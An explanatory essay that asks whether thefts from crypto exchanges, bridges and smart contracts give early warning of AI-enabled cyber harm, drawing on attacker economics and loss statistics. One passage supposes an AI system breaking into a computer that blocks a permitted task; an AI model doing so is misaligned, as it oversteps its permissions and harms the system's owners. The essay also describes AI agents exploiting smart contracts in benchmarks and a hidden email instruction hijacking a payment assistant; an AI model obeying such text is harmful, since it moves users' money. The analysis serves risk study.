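# High-value crypto targets as early warning of AI-enabled cyber harm

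## What does it mean for rich targets to give early warning of AI-enabled cyber harm?

A cryptocurrency is a digital asset recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and anyone can read. Companies and programs that deal in crypto hold large amounts of it in a few places, which thieves have targeted for years. If artificial intelligence (AI) makes computer attacks cheaper or more successful, attackers who work for money should use it first where one success pays the most. Rich crypto targets are such places, so a change in thefts from them might warn of harm that will later reach banks, hospitals and ordinary firms.

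Each step of that argument could fail. Attackers may gain more from AI by going after small, neglected targets. Other sectors may suffer at the same time as crypto, which would leave no time for a warning. Thefts may also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Where the money sits

An exchange is a company that trades crypto and holds its customers' coins. It does this by holding private keys, which are secret numbers that authorise transfers from particular addresses on the ledger, so whoever controls the keys controls the coins. *Improving security for users of decentralized exchanges through multiparty computation* (2021) attributes criminals' strong interest in exchanges to the pooling of all users' coins. Exchanges keep some keys in hot storage, on devices with a network connection, and others in cold storage, on devices that stay offline. Cold storage reduces attacks over the network,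 but someone has to act by hand to reach the coins (*Evolving Bitcoin Custody*, 2023), so an exchange that pays out withdrawals all day cannot keep all its keys offline.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules, without a person approving each transfer. Lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. In May 2026 the Miami Herald put the sector's size at $130 billion (*Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector*). Users deposit coins into a contract, which pays out to anyone who meets the conditions in its code, including a thief who meets them in a way the programmers did not foresee. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on smart contracts in a project with the AI developer Anthropic, give the example of Balancer, a trading application. In November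 2025 an attacker used a flaw in how Balancer rounded numbers to withdraw over $120 million of other people's money.

A bridge moves assets between blockchains, usually by locking them on one and issuing claims on another. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) describes the steps. A user locks coins in a contract on the first blockchain. Intermediaries carry evidence of the deposit to the second blockchain, where another contract checks it and creates an equivalent token. To go back, the user destroys the token and the bridge releases the original coins. Until then, the locked coins accumulate and back every token issued on the second blockchain. The evidence is the weak spot, because one blockchain cannot read another. The bridge has to rely on somebody's report of what happened there, and an attacker who can fake that report can take all the locked coins.

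The last term is the signing system, meaning the keys, devices and people that together authorise a transfer of funds. Many signing systems have several keys and require a minimum number of them to sign. The bridge Ronin required five signatures out of nine, and it lost its funds when an attacker got hold of five keys. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) contrasts that theft with the one at Wormhole, another bridge, where every key stayed safe but a bug in the signature check let the attacker create funds without valid signatures. Wormhole was a code exploit, a theft that uses a flaw in a smart contract. Ronin was an infrastructure compromise, which goes through keys, staff, suppliers or signing systems rather than the contract's code. Attackers can also get in without stealing keys. After the $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026, the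 company found no sign of a leaked key and suspected that the attacker had submitted withdrawals through an engineer's laptop (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*).

The difference between the two kinds of theft matters for any claim about AI, because a system that is good at one may not be good at the other. Reading code well helps with a code exploit, but an infrastructure compromise may depend more on deceiving an employee or breaking into a laptop.

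### Why crypto suits the test

Most computer crime is hard to measure. A firm that pays a ransom may tell nobody, and an analyst who wants to put a dollar value on an ordinary software flaw has to guess at its users, its knock-on effects and the cost of repair. Crypto removes much of this guesswork because balances are recorded on public ledgers, where attackers can see beforehand how much there is to steal and everyone else can see when it is taken. Xiao and colleagues chose smart contracts for their tests because they could run an attack on a simulated copy of a blockchain and measure the takings in dollars.

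Transfers are also hard to reverse. A bank can block a suspicious payment, but nobody can undo a blockchain transaction, so a successful break-in yields money at once. Stolen funds can sometimes be frozen, though, as Binance did with just under half of what it lost.

The counts of bridge incidents are good but not exact. Ahmadvand and colleagues list 72 between June 2021 and July 2026, with losses of $3.52 billion. Samiha and colleagues list 48 between January 2022 and August 2026, with losses of $2.68 billion. The gap is partly because the first list starts earlier, and probably also because the two have different rules about what to include. Ahmadvand and colleagues, for instance, include seven incidents with no losses. A forecaster who uses these figures should use one list throughout.

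Crypto might suffer early mainly because its code is public, not because the prizes are large. Defenders usually know their own systems better than attackers do, but Fortune's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026), written from inside the exchange Coinbase, points out that DeFi code runs in the open, so both sides see the same thing. Xiao and colleagues likewise expect that open-source code may face automated scrutiny first, followed by proprietary software as AI agents get better at reconstructing how it works. If openness matters most, attackers should exploit small contracts as early as large ones, and the next victims should be other users of open code. If value matters most, the next victims should be other holders of large sums.

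### What counts as AI-enabled

AI-enabled harm is harm from an attack that the attacker's use of AI made possible, cheaper, faster or larger. A thief who asked a chatbot a few questions has not caused AI-enabled harm if the thief would have stolen the same sum at the same speed and cost without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks such harm into an actor, a target and a vector, which is the chain of events linking the two. It measures the result in dollars, though it also lists psychological, reputational and physical harms. Forecasters can use crypto thefts as evidence about financial losses, but can learn very little from them about a hospital attack that mainly harms patients.

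Investigators seldom know what difference AI made to an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow confident attribution, because an apparent effect of AI may have other causes. Researchers told the Miami Herald that they infer AI use from an attack's sophistication, its methods and how hard the target would have been to find. They also took the sudden rise in thefts as a sign of AI use. A forecaster who treats that rise as proof of AI use cannot then cite the same thefts to show that AI causes more theft. Better evidence comes from the companies that run the models. In November 2025 Anthropic, which could observe how its own system was used, disclosed that attackers had manipulated its model Claude in attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded.

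The phrase "AI attack" also covers three different situations, and the early-warning argument fits them unequally.

The definition above covers the ordinary case, in which an attacker uses AI as a tool to search code for flaws, write convincing messages or plan an operation. The attacker chooses the target and weighs the reward, so the economic argument applies in full.

In another case, a criminal turns the victim's own AI tool against it. For example, a firm might let an AI assistant read its email and make payments, and the assistant might follow an instruction that a criminal has hidden in an email. The criminal may have used no AI at all. This kind of harm will appear first at firms that let AI tools move money, so where it appears depends as much on who adopts such tools early as on who is rich.

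Finally, an AI system might attack without anyone telling it to, for example by breaking into a computer that stood in the way of a permitted task. No one chooses the target for its value in that case, so there is no reason to expect the harm to fall on the richest target. A forecaster who counts these cases together with thefts that criminals commit using AI will make it harder to see whether the thefts concentrate on the richest targets, which is the one pattern that follows from the argument.

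### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists call a measure that gives early warning a leading indicator. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sorts economic measures by whether they change before, with, or after the economy as a whole. Housing permits are a leading indicator. Builders need a permit before they can start work on a house, so permits tend to fall before a recession. Employment is a coincident indicator because it moves with the economy. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because it changes direction later.

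The total stolen from crypto exchanges and bridges is a lagging indicator of harm to crypto, so it can only be a leading indicator of harm elsewhere. The handbook advises that leading indicators mean more when analysts read them alongside coincident and lagging ones. This is difficult for cyber harm because other sectors have no public count as good as crypto's, which makes it hard to check whether crypto thefts gave early warning of harm in those sectors.

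### Three claims inside one

The early-warning idea combines three claims, about order, share and timing, and any one of them could be true without the others.

The claim about order is that the first AI-enabled harms fall on rich targets. Testing it means comparing the dates of the earliest well-attested cases in each sector. The Anthropic disclosure already complicates the claim, since its targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The comparison is also biased because a theft from a crypto bridge is public within minutes, whereas a manufacturer may keep a break-in quiet for a year or for good. Crypto will therefore tend to look like the first sector hit even when it wasn't.

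The claim about share is that rich targets account for most of the money stolen in AI-enabled attacks. Testing it requires an estimate of the total stolen in such attacks across all sectors, and a judgement about whether AI enabled each large theft. In Samiha and colleagues' data, the ten largest of 48 bridge incidents make up 92.4% of the losses, so misjudging one or two thefts could reverse the result.

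Crypto is a leading indicator only if changes at rich targets come before changes in other sectors, with a gap long enough for somebody to act on. Crypto could be hit first and lose the most money and still give no useful warning if banks were hit in the same month. It could also account for a small share of the total harm and give good warning, as housing permits do for an economy in which most people do not build houses. Reports from other sectors therefore deserve as much attention as the crypto thefts. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. Any lead crypto has over conventional finance may be short.

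### The rival: the long tail

The main rival view holds that AI helps attackers most against the many small targets that each hold little value. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable victim and using one crude method against millions. Large language models can cheaply adapt an attack to each victim, which makes it worthwhile to attack many targets that were never worth a human's time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks. On this view, forecasters should look for early warning among small targets rather than at the largest exchanges.

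In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues went further and judged it unlikely that the models of the time would much help a well-resourced group steal millions from a single victim. That judgment has not held up well. By December, Xiao and colleagues' AI agents had produced working exploits for 207 of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had hacked. The amount taken depended mainly on how much a contract held and had no meaningful link to the complexity of its code. If that holds generally, richer targets are not necessarily harder to exploit, which favours the rich-target view. But the sample included only contracts that had already been hacked and left out thefts through stolen keys or deceived staff, so it is weak evidence about a well-guarded exchange.

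*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), drawing on assessments by OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, forecasts that most criminals will use AI to speed up methods they already know, and that only highly capable groups will get the full benefit of the most advanced models in the near term. Those groups are the most likely to attempt a very large theft. Both views could then be right about different attackers, with less capable criminals attacking many smaller targets while a few strong groups go after the largest holdings.

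In April 2026 the number of DeFi exploits reached a record, almost double the figure for March, and most of them were small. DL News has described hackers who now use AI for the tedious work and search everything, even for a few hundred dollars. Two thefts that month, from the trading platform Drift and KelpDAO's bridge, together took almost $600 million, and some investigators suspect AI was used in both. Those two thefts made up nearly all of the month's losses, so the many small exploits would show up in a count of thefts but barely in the dollar total.

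## When does an attack pay, and how does AI change the sum?

AI could lead thieves first to the richest crypto targets or to the long tail of small ones. Which it does depends on the part of an attacker's costs and gains that it changes most. Suppose an attacker spends a sum *c* on one attempt, succeeds with probability *p*, and takes a prize worth *V* on success. Over many such attempts, the average profit on each is:

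expected profit = *pV* − *c*

An attempt pays on average when *pV* is larger than *c*, so the prize must be worth more than *c*/*p*, the break-even value. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in fifty, the break-even value is $500,000. The same attempt on a $1 million prize has an expected profit of $10,000. The attacker return is the expected profit divided by the cost, which here is 100%.

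In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) counts every expense in the cost of an attack, including the work of finding a suitable victim and turning access into money. He rejects treating this cost as negligible. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would swamp all other traffic. He sees cost as the main thing holding attackers back, so a cheap substitute for skilled labour could matter a great deal.

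The prize is what the attacker can extract, which may have little to do with the victim's wealth. Ransomware groups lock a victim's files and demand payment. According to SC Media, a manufacturer with $50 million in revenue can be a better target for them than a Fortune 500 company, which has backups and lawyers who can delay payment. In crypto, the victim's holdings are a better guide to the prize, because a thief who gains control of coins can move them without the victim's cooperation.

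### One attack, many victims

An attacker can often use the same exploit on more than one victim. Carlini and colleagues model the value of an attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the one-time cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it.

Criminals have mostly ignored software with few users, even though it tends to be badly protected, because an exploit for it reaches fewer victims without being proportionally cheaper. A program with 10,000 users offers a thousandth as many victims as one with 10 million, but an exploit for it costs more than a thousandth as much. Ransomware attackers have treated all their victims alike because working out what each person would pay most to protect used to take a human's time.

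Carlini and colleagues tested how far AI had changed this by giving 200 little-used Chrome extensions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. It could not confirm the flaws itself, so the researchers checked them by hand and found 19 were real, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The researchers judged that such an attack would not yet pay, because companies with millions of users were offering an average bounty of only $501 for the same type of flaw. They expected that to change once equally capable models cost much less.

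A model's mistakes reduce the profits of this business only a little. If one attempt in ten fails because the model has imagined a flaw, the attacker loses about a tenth of the takings. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise uses a threat model in which the attacker wants the largest total profit from a large and varied population of targets, and can accept a low success rate as long as each attempt is cheap.

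### Why effort needs a rich and visible victim

Some attacks still need work on each victim. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares them with scalable attacks such as mass email, whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked. The income from either kind is the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average value taken from each victim. For the same spending, a mass attacker reaches far more people, so a targeted attacker has to succeed more often or take more from each victim to earn as much.

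An attacker who gives each victim personal attention reaches far fewer people for the same money than one who sends spam. Herley takes the case of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would buy an hour of minimum-wage labour on each of 386 people, about one for every 900,000 emails. Personal attention raises the success rate by a far smaller factor. In one experiment, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many.

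The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims worth far more than the average. Herley concludes that this works only if value is concentrated, so that a few victims hold most of it, and visible, so that the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth in the United States is concentrated, since fewer than 2% of people have more than the average. Targeted attackers ignore nearly everyone else, which helps explain why most careless internet users come to no harm.

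*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) takes the same puzzle further with the example of a thief who wants to rob people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do so, a program can find the dog's name for 1%, and it can find the bank username for 1%. The thief then gets into one account for every million people attacked, and a hundred thieves with the same idea would have to share that one account. A thief cannot pick out these easy targets without paying to attack everybody, so the careful majority protects the careless few.

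### Why public ledgers suit the targeted attacker

Smart contracts meet both of Herley's conditions unusually well. A few hold very large sums, and their balances are public, as their code often is. *SEASONED* (2025), a paper on detecting contracts written to rob other contracts, assumes that attackers can obtain every contract's source and compiled code. An attacker can also rehearse a theft on a copy of the blockchain, as Xiao and colleagues' AI agents did in their tests. A failed attempt there takes some search time but does not alert the victim.

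An attacker who can read every contract and check which ones fail can find the badly written ones among the well-written ones. This removes much of the protection that Florêncio and Herley describe.

Exchanges are less exposed in this respect. An attacker may know roughly how much an exchange holds but not which employee would open a malicious file, or what checks the signing system applies to a withdrawal. In his 2016 paper, Herley calls a target viable only if the attack will succeed and the thief can turn it into money, and he shows how hard it is to find viable targets when they are rare. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. A smart contract's code can supply that sign, but there is no equally reliable sign for an exchange's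 staff.

Even in DeFi, attackers take only a small share of the visible money. *Beyond Detection* (2026) puts the value held there at over $69 billion in 2026 and losses to exploits at $512 million in 2025, or under 1%. For most contracts, the chance of success must therefore be low or the cost of finding a flaw high, and AI could change either.

### Two invented examples

The next table uses made-up numbers to show what happens when AI changes only the cost of an attempt or only its chance of success. In the first case, AI cuts the cost from $20,000 to $20 while the chance of success stays at 1%. In the second, AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% while the cost stays at $2 million.

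| Case | Prize | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Expected profit | Break-even value | Attacker return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract, before AI | $100,000 | 1% | $20,000 | −$19,000 | $2 million | −95% |
| Small contract, with AI | $100,000 | 1% | $20 | $980 | $2,000 | 4,900% |
| Large exchange, before AI | $1 billion | 0.1% | $2 million | −$1 million | $2 billion | −50% |
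| Large exchange, with AI | $1 billion | 1% | $2 million | $8 million | $200 million | 400% |

The lower cost makes every contract that holds between $2,000 and $2 million worth attacking. Attackers save $19,980 an attempt however much a contract holds, so the expected profit on a $100 million contract rises by only about 2%.

Raising an attack's chance of success is worth more when the target is larger. An increase from 0.1% to 1% adds $9 million to the expected takings from a $1 billion target, but only $900 for a $100,000 target. So AI should help attackers most against large targets if it mainly makes difficult attacks succeed more often, and against small targets if it mainly makes attacks cheaper.

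If the long-tail view is right, the number of thefts should rise first and the typical theft should get smaller, as attackers go after many victims they used to ignore. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* expects this for ordinary businesses, arguing that a small firm no longer has to be valuable in itself to be caught in an automated campaign. If the rich-target view is right, very large thefts should become more frequent first, at organisations that attackers had previously failed to break into or had not thought worth trying, while the number of small thefts changes little.

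### Who gains first

AI will probably lower the cost of attacks first, because this requires only a model that can do cheaply what a fairly skilled person can already do. Lower costs also suit criminals with little money. At $20 an attempt and a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts cost $2,000 and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

To raise the success rate against a well-defended exchange, a model has to do better than experts who have already tried. The attacker also needs enough money to survive repeated failures. In the invented example, ten attempts cost $20 million and have a 90% chance of bringing in nothing. An average profit of $8 million is not much use to a gang that goes broke before it succeeds, and there are too few billion-dollar targets for anyone to rely on the average. A state, or a gang that is already very rich, can afford to keep failing.

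Smart contracts complicate this order. If rich contracts are no harder to exploit, as Xiao and colleagues' results suggest, an attacker with cheap attempts should start with the richest and work down. But those contracts were already worth attacking when an attempt cost $20,000, so thieves and auditors have had more reason to look for their flaws, and the easy ones may be gone. Small contracts are more likely to have flaws nobody has looked for. The number of thefts should therefore increase most among contracts that have only just become worth attacking, even if attackers prefer rich ones.

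Evidence from outside crypto is inconclusive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits the risk from an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. It estimates that the AI of 2025 raised the total risk in seven of nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect in one of the scenarios, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success. Some of this is to be expected, since a probability cannot go above 100%, but the long-tail prediction depends on the quantities they agreed on least. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

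According to netwars' *The Sutton effect*, a study that Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas presented at a 2026 workshop on the economics of security found that AI-assisted coding had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business. Price probably isn't the obstacle, since criminals can rent models built for scams for as little as $30 a month. One explanation is that low-level cybercrime was already heavily automated. Another is that the hard part was always getting the money, not writing the code. If the second is right, AI should make more difference in crypto, where a successful exploit delivers the money directly. The record number of DeFi exploits in April 2026, most of them small, is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

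### Would strong states gain anything?

Carlini and colleagues doubted that the models of May 2025 would help well-resourced states much, because the models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and because a state that attempts a sophisticated attack already has the resources it needs.

The first reason no longer holds for later models, at least for smart contracts. The model that Carlini and colleagues used on browser extensions could describe a flaw but could not carry out the attack. By December 2025, Xiao and colleagues' agents could do both. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (June 2026) reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken $57.4 million in simulated thefts at a cost of $2.39 a case. Those cases came from real incidents, so every contract had a flaw that a human had already found. The tests are strong evidence that models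 can exploit code, but weaker evidence that they would beat a state's best team on a contract that nobody has broken.

The first reason also applied less widely than it seemed to. Carlini and colleagues themselves cite studies suggesting that models had already matched human experts at writing phishing messages, including ones aimed at a particular person. An infrastructure compromise can begin with phishing, so models could have helped a state that targets exchanges even in 2025.

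The second reason is about what states already have, so better models do not refute it. It is still doubtful, because AI could let a state attempt more operations with the same staff. North Korea's hackers steal crypto to raise money, and however large their budget, they have a limited number of skilled people. If AI let them mount forty operations a year instead of ten, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 10% to about 33%. The state would gain a great deal even though no single operation was more likely to succeed.

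### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that attackers have no rivals. Florêncio and Herley point out that when several attackers can break into the same account, each gets on average only a share of it. Attackers who work independently and each have a 1% chance of success will seldom break into the same account. Attackers who rent the same AI model are likely to find the same flaws in the same contracts. If ten of them do, the first takes everything, the average takings fall to a tenth, and the break-even value in the first example rises from $2,000 to $20,000. More of the long tail would still become worth attacking, but not as much as if there were no rivals. Rivalry also rewards speed, so thieves will probably strike sooner after money arrives in a flawed contract.

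Attackers can run short of experts as well as money. The small contract in the table gives a return of 4,900%, but the expected profit is only $980. The large exchange gives a much lower return but an expected profit of $8 million. A lone criminal with a few hundred dollars should choose the contract, while a group with plenty of money but only enough experts for one operation should choose the exchange.

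Laundering can also be the bottleneck. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords use money mules, who receive the payment and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than of passwords, limits this kind of theft. Crypto thieves do not need mules to make a transfer final, but they still have to turn the coins into money they can spend. A group that is already laundering as much as it can therefore gains little from another large theft.

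*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) works out the break-even condition from the defender's side. An attack stops paying when the defender's chance of blocking it is greater than 1 − *c*/*V*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *V* is the value of the prize. For a $2 million prize, the defender has to block more than 99% of attempts if each costs $20,000, and more than 99.999% if each costs $20.

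*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models security as a race to find a flaw, in which the defender moves first. The attacker gives up once the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by the rate of repairing them, reaches a threshold. That threshold is proportional to the prize and to the attacker's skill at searching, and inversely proportional to the cost of attacking. If AI cut that cost a thousandfold and changed nothing else, the defender would need a product a thousand times as large, for example by both finding and repairing flaws about 32 times as fast. AI can also speed up the defender's search, so the outcome depends partly on whether repairs keep up. In the model, an attacker who hasn't given up may at first search harder as the defender improves, even though the chance of a break-in falls or stays the same, so a rise in attempted attacks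 is poor evidence that defenders are losing.

A different model, in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), gives some support to the rich-target view. Attackers in this model use AI partly to weaken the AI defences they face, so they gain more from investing in AI when the defender has invested more. If the richest organisations buy the most defence, they also give attackers the strongest reason to use their best tools. Adopting AI also has a fixed cost in the model, which is easier to justify for a large prize.

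Very large prizes can also be harder and riskier to take. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on systems that many financial firms share. These are the best-defended targets, and a break-in invites retaliation and makes the attacker a police priority. An attacker who works for profit may reasonably prefer a smaller, less well-defended target. The same reasoning applies to a major exchange, so a forecaster should not assume that difficulty and risk stay the same as the prize grows.

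That deterrent works only on attackers who care about cost. The paper contrasts profit-seekers with a state preparing to disrupt an enemy's economy, which hardly cares what an attack costs, and with an attacker who simply wants to do damage. Costs steer most criminals away from shared financial systems but do not stop the few attackers who could do the worst harm. The paper concludes that we can learn very little about a deliberate attempt to bring down the financial system from the long record of criminal attacks it has absorbed without lasting damage. A record of crypto thefts has the same limitation, because a state that wanted to halt payments rather than make money could strike with no earlier rise in thefts.

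## How concentrated are the losses, and how much do they move by chance?

The long-tail view predicts more thefts, but smaller ones, and the rich-target view predicts more very large thefts. Neither change is easy to detect in the data, because a few thefts account for most of the money stolen, and whether one of them happens in a given year depends partly on luck.

### The totals

Chainalysis, a firm that traces stolen coins, counted $3.41 billion in thefts from January to early December 2025, against $3.38 billion in 2024, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). A single $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit made up about 44% of the 2025 total. The three largest hacks made up 69% of losses at services, meaning exchanges, DeFi applications and other businesses rather than people's own wallets. Chainalysis also found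 that the largest hack was over 1,000 times the size of the median one, which Payment Expert (2025) reports had never happened before in the firm's data.

TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reports 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, the most the company has recorded in any six months, with total losses of $972 million. The median theft was about $219,000 and the mean was $4.7 million. Smart contract exploits made up 125 of the thefts. Infrastructure compromises were about 15% of incidents but accounted for roughly 76% of losses, mostly from the April thefts from KelpDAO ($292 million) and Drift ($285 million).

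Losses rose again in the third quarter. In one tally reported in EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026), losses were $1.28 billion across 268 incidents, up from $820 million across 222 in the second quarter. Two other tallies show nearly as much lost, $1.18 billion and $1.17 billion, in fewer than half as many incidents.

The Binance theft in October accounts for $6.3 billion of the losses in 2026. The security firm CertiK counted about $9.2 billion in losses by the end of October, $6.5 billion of it in that month, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Without the Binance theft, the ten-month total is about $2.9 billion. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports another $268 million in November, which brings the total for the year through November to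 roughly $9.5 billion with Binance and $3.2 billion without it.

Another tally, *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026), puts losses at $8.74 billion for 2026 up to early November and $2.51 billion for all of 2025. Without the largest theft in each year, the totals are about $2.4 billion and about $1 billion, so 2026 was worse even without Binance. But KelpDAO and Drift account for some $580 million of the remaining 2026 losses, and a forecaster has no good reason to exclude only the largest theft. Excluding Binance also doesn't give a truer estimate of risk, because thefts like that one are what the forecaster most wants to foresee.

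### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of losses from the largest theft, or the largest three. Another is the ratio of the mean loss per theft to the median, which is about 21 in TRM Labs' figures for the first half of 2026. It would be close to 1 if most thefts were similar in size.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, takes account of every theft. It is the sum of the squared shares. Suppose thieves steal $100 million in a month, in five thefts of $60 million, $20 million, $10 million, $5 million and $5 million. The index is:

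0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415

Five equal-sized thefts would give an index of 0.2. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal thefts that would be just as concentrated, which is 2.4 for the uneven month and 5 for the even one.

For the real tallies, the largest thefts alone give a minimum value for the index. KelpDAO and Drift made up 30% and 29% of TRM Labs' total for the first half of 2026, which gives 0.18 before adding the other 205 thefts. The losses from all 207 thefts were as concentrated as if there had been fewer than six thefts of equal size.

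The table gives the same calculation for other periods. It draws partly on *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), which presents figures from the tracing firm Global Ledger, and *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026), which analysed 218 thefts from the archive of rekt.news, a site that writes up crypto hacks. The October row uses a tally from EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026).

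| Tally and period | Thefts | Total | Largest theft | Three largest | Herfindahl index (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, first half of 2025 | 83 | $2.3 billion | 65% | over 65% | 0.43 |
| TRM Labs, first half of 2026 | 207 | $972 million | 30% | over 59% | 0.18 |
| Sypalo and Syrotin, first half of 2026 | 224 | $1.32 billion | 22% | 64% | 0.14 |
| Beyer, January 2022 to March 2026 | 218 | $7.76 billion | 18% | 34% | 0.05 |
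| EconoTimes, October 2026 | 45 | $6.47 billion | 97% | over 97% | 0.95 |

Losses tend to look more concentrated over short periods than long ones, because a single huge theft makes up a larger share of one month's losses than of four years' losses. Beyer's window has the lowest index, yet eight thefts still account for half of its losses and twenty for 71%. The Binance theft alone was about four-fifths as large as all 218 thefts in that window combined.

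The measures can also move for different reasons. In TRM Labs' data for the first half of 2026, the largest theft was about 1,300 times the median, although it was only a fifth the size of the Bybit theft. Many small thefts can lower the median, so this ratio can rise even if no large theft gets larger. The Herfindahl index hardly responds to small thefts. Adding a hundred thefts of $100,000 each to TRM Labs' figures would lower the median but move the index only from 0.176 to 0.173. The count and the median are therefore more useful for tracking the long tail of small thefts, while the index and the largest shares are more useful for tracking thefts from rich targets.

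### Money stolen and money exposed

All these figures describe what thieves took. The economic argument is about what they could have taken, which is a different quantity.

Bundi (2026), in *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, provides data on both. He merged seven public lists of incidents into 1,075 losses at DeFi applications between February 2020 and May 2026, totalling $9.45 billion, and set them against the value held in each part of the sector over the latest year. For the five parts where he had a clean measure of holdings, the shares are:

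| Type of application | Share of value exposed | Share of value stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 24% | 38% |
| Lending | 32% | 26% |
| Derivatives | 32% | 9% |
| Trading | 7% | 16% |
| Yield products | 5% | 11% |

Bridges lost more than their share of the holdings and derivatives far less, so value alone does not predict where the losses fall. The comparison is rough because it compares six years of thefts with one year of holdings, and money may have moved into derivatives only recently. The holdings also total over $200 billion, far more than the other estimates of DeFi's size, probably because the same deposit can pass through several applications and be counted in each.

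Holdings also vary widely within a sector. Among large lending applications, Aave V3 held $11.85 billion in June 2026 and SparkLend held $3.41 billion. The largest loss in Bundi's data, the $624 million theft from the Ronin bridge, was about 5% of what Aave V3 held. But Aave V3 held about 6% of the value exposed in the five sectors, and the Ronin theft was about 7% of all the money stolen. By this measure, exposed value in DeFi was no more concentrated than the thefts were.

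*A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (2024) models the share of its funds that each DeFi application lost in an incident. Many lost everything, but larger ones were less likely to, possibly because they have better defences or because they spread their money over separate contracts that a thief has to empty one by one.

Most flawed contracts hold too little money to matter. Beyer cites a 2021 study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and the funds at risk sat in a small number of contracts. Thefts are also concentrated on two blockchains, Ethereum and BNB Chain, which account for 89% of the thefts in Beyer's data and 94% of the losses. He suggests that other blockchains may have withstood attacks, or may not yet hold enough money to be worth a serious effort. The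 $223 million theft in 2025 from Cetus, on the Sui blockchain, gives some support to the second explanation.

An exchange's exposure depends on how much one signing system can move, rather than on its total holdings. Rivas describes a hypothetical firm with $20 million whose everyday approval process can transfer all of it. If the firm limits that process to $1 million and requires separate approval for the rest, a breach is just as likely but costs a twentieth as much. Thieves took the Binance money from hot wallets, so the relevant prize was the balance of those wallets, excluding the exchange's cold storage.

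Some models assume that attackers prefer rich targets, which a forecaster needs to test. Bundi, for example, spreads losses across individual applications by supposing that an incident strikes each one in proportion to the value it holds. This convention, borrowed from banking, is reasonable for applications with too few incidents to analyse alone, but it is not evidence of that preference.

### Why the count is better evidence than the total

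Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, TRM Labs' incident count rose from 83 to 207, while the amount stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. These two changes are not equally strong evidence.

If thefts happen independently at a steady rate, the standard error of a count is about its square root, and the standard error of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum. Here that is √290, or about 17. The observed difference of 124 is about seven times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

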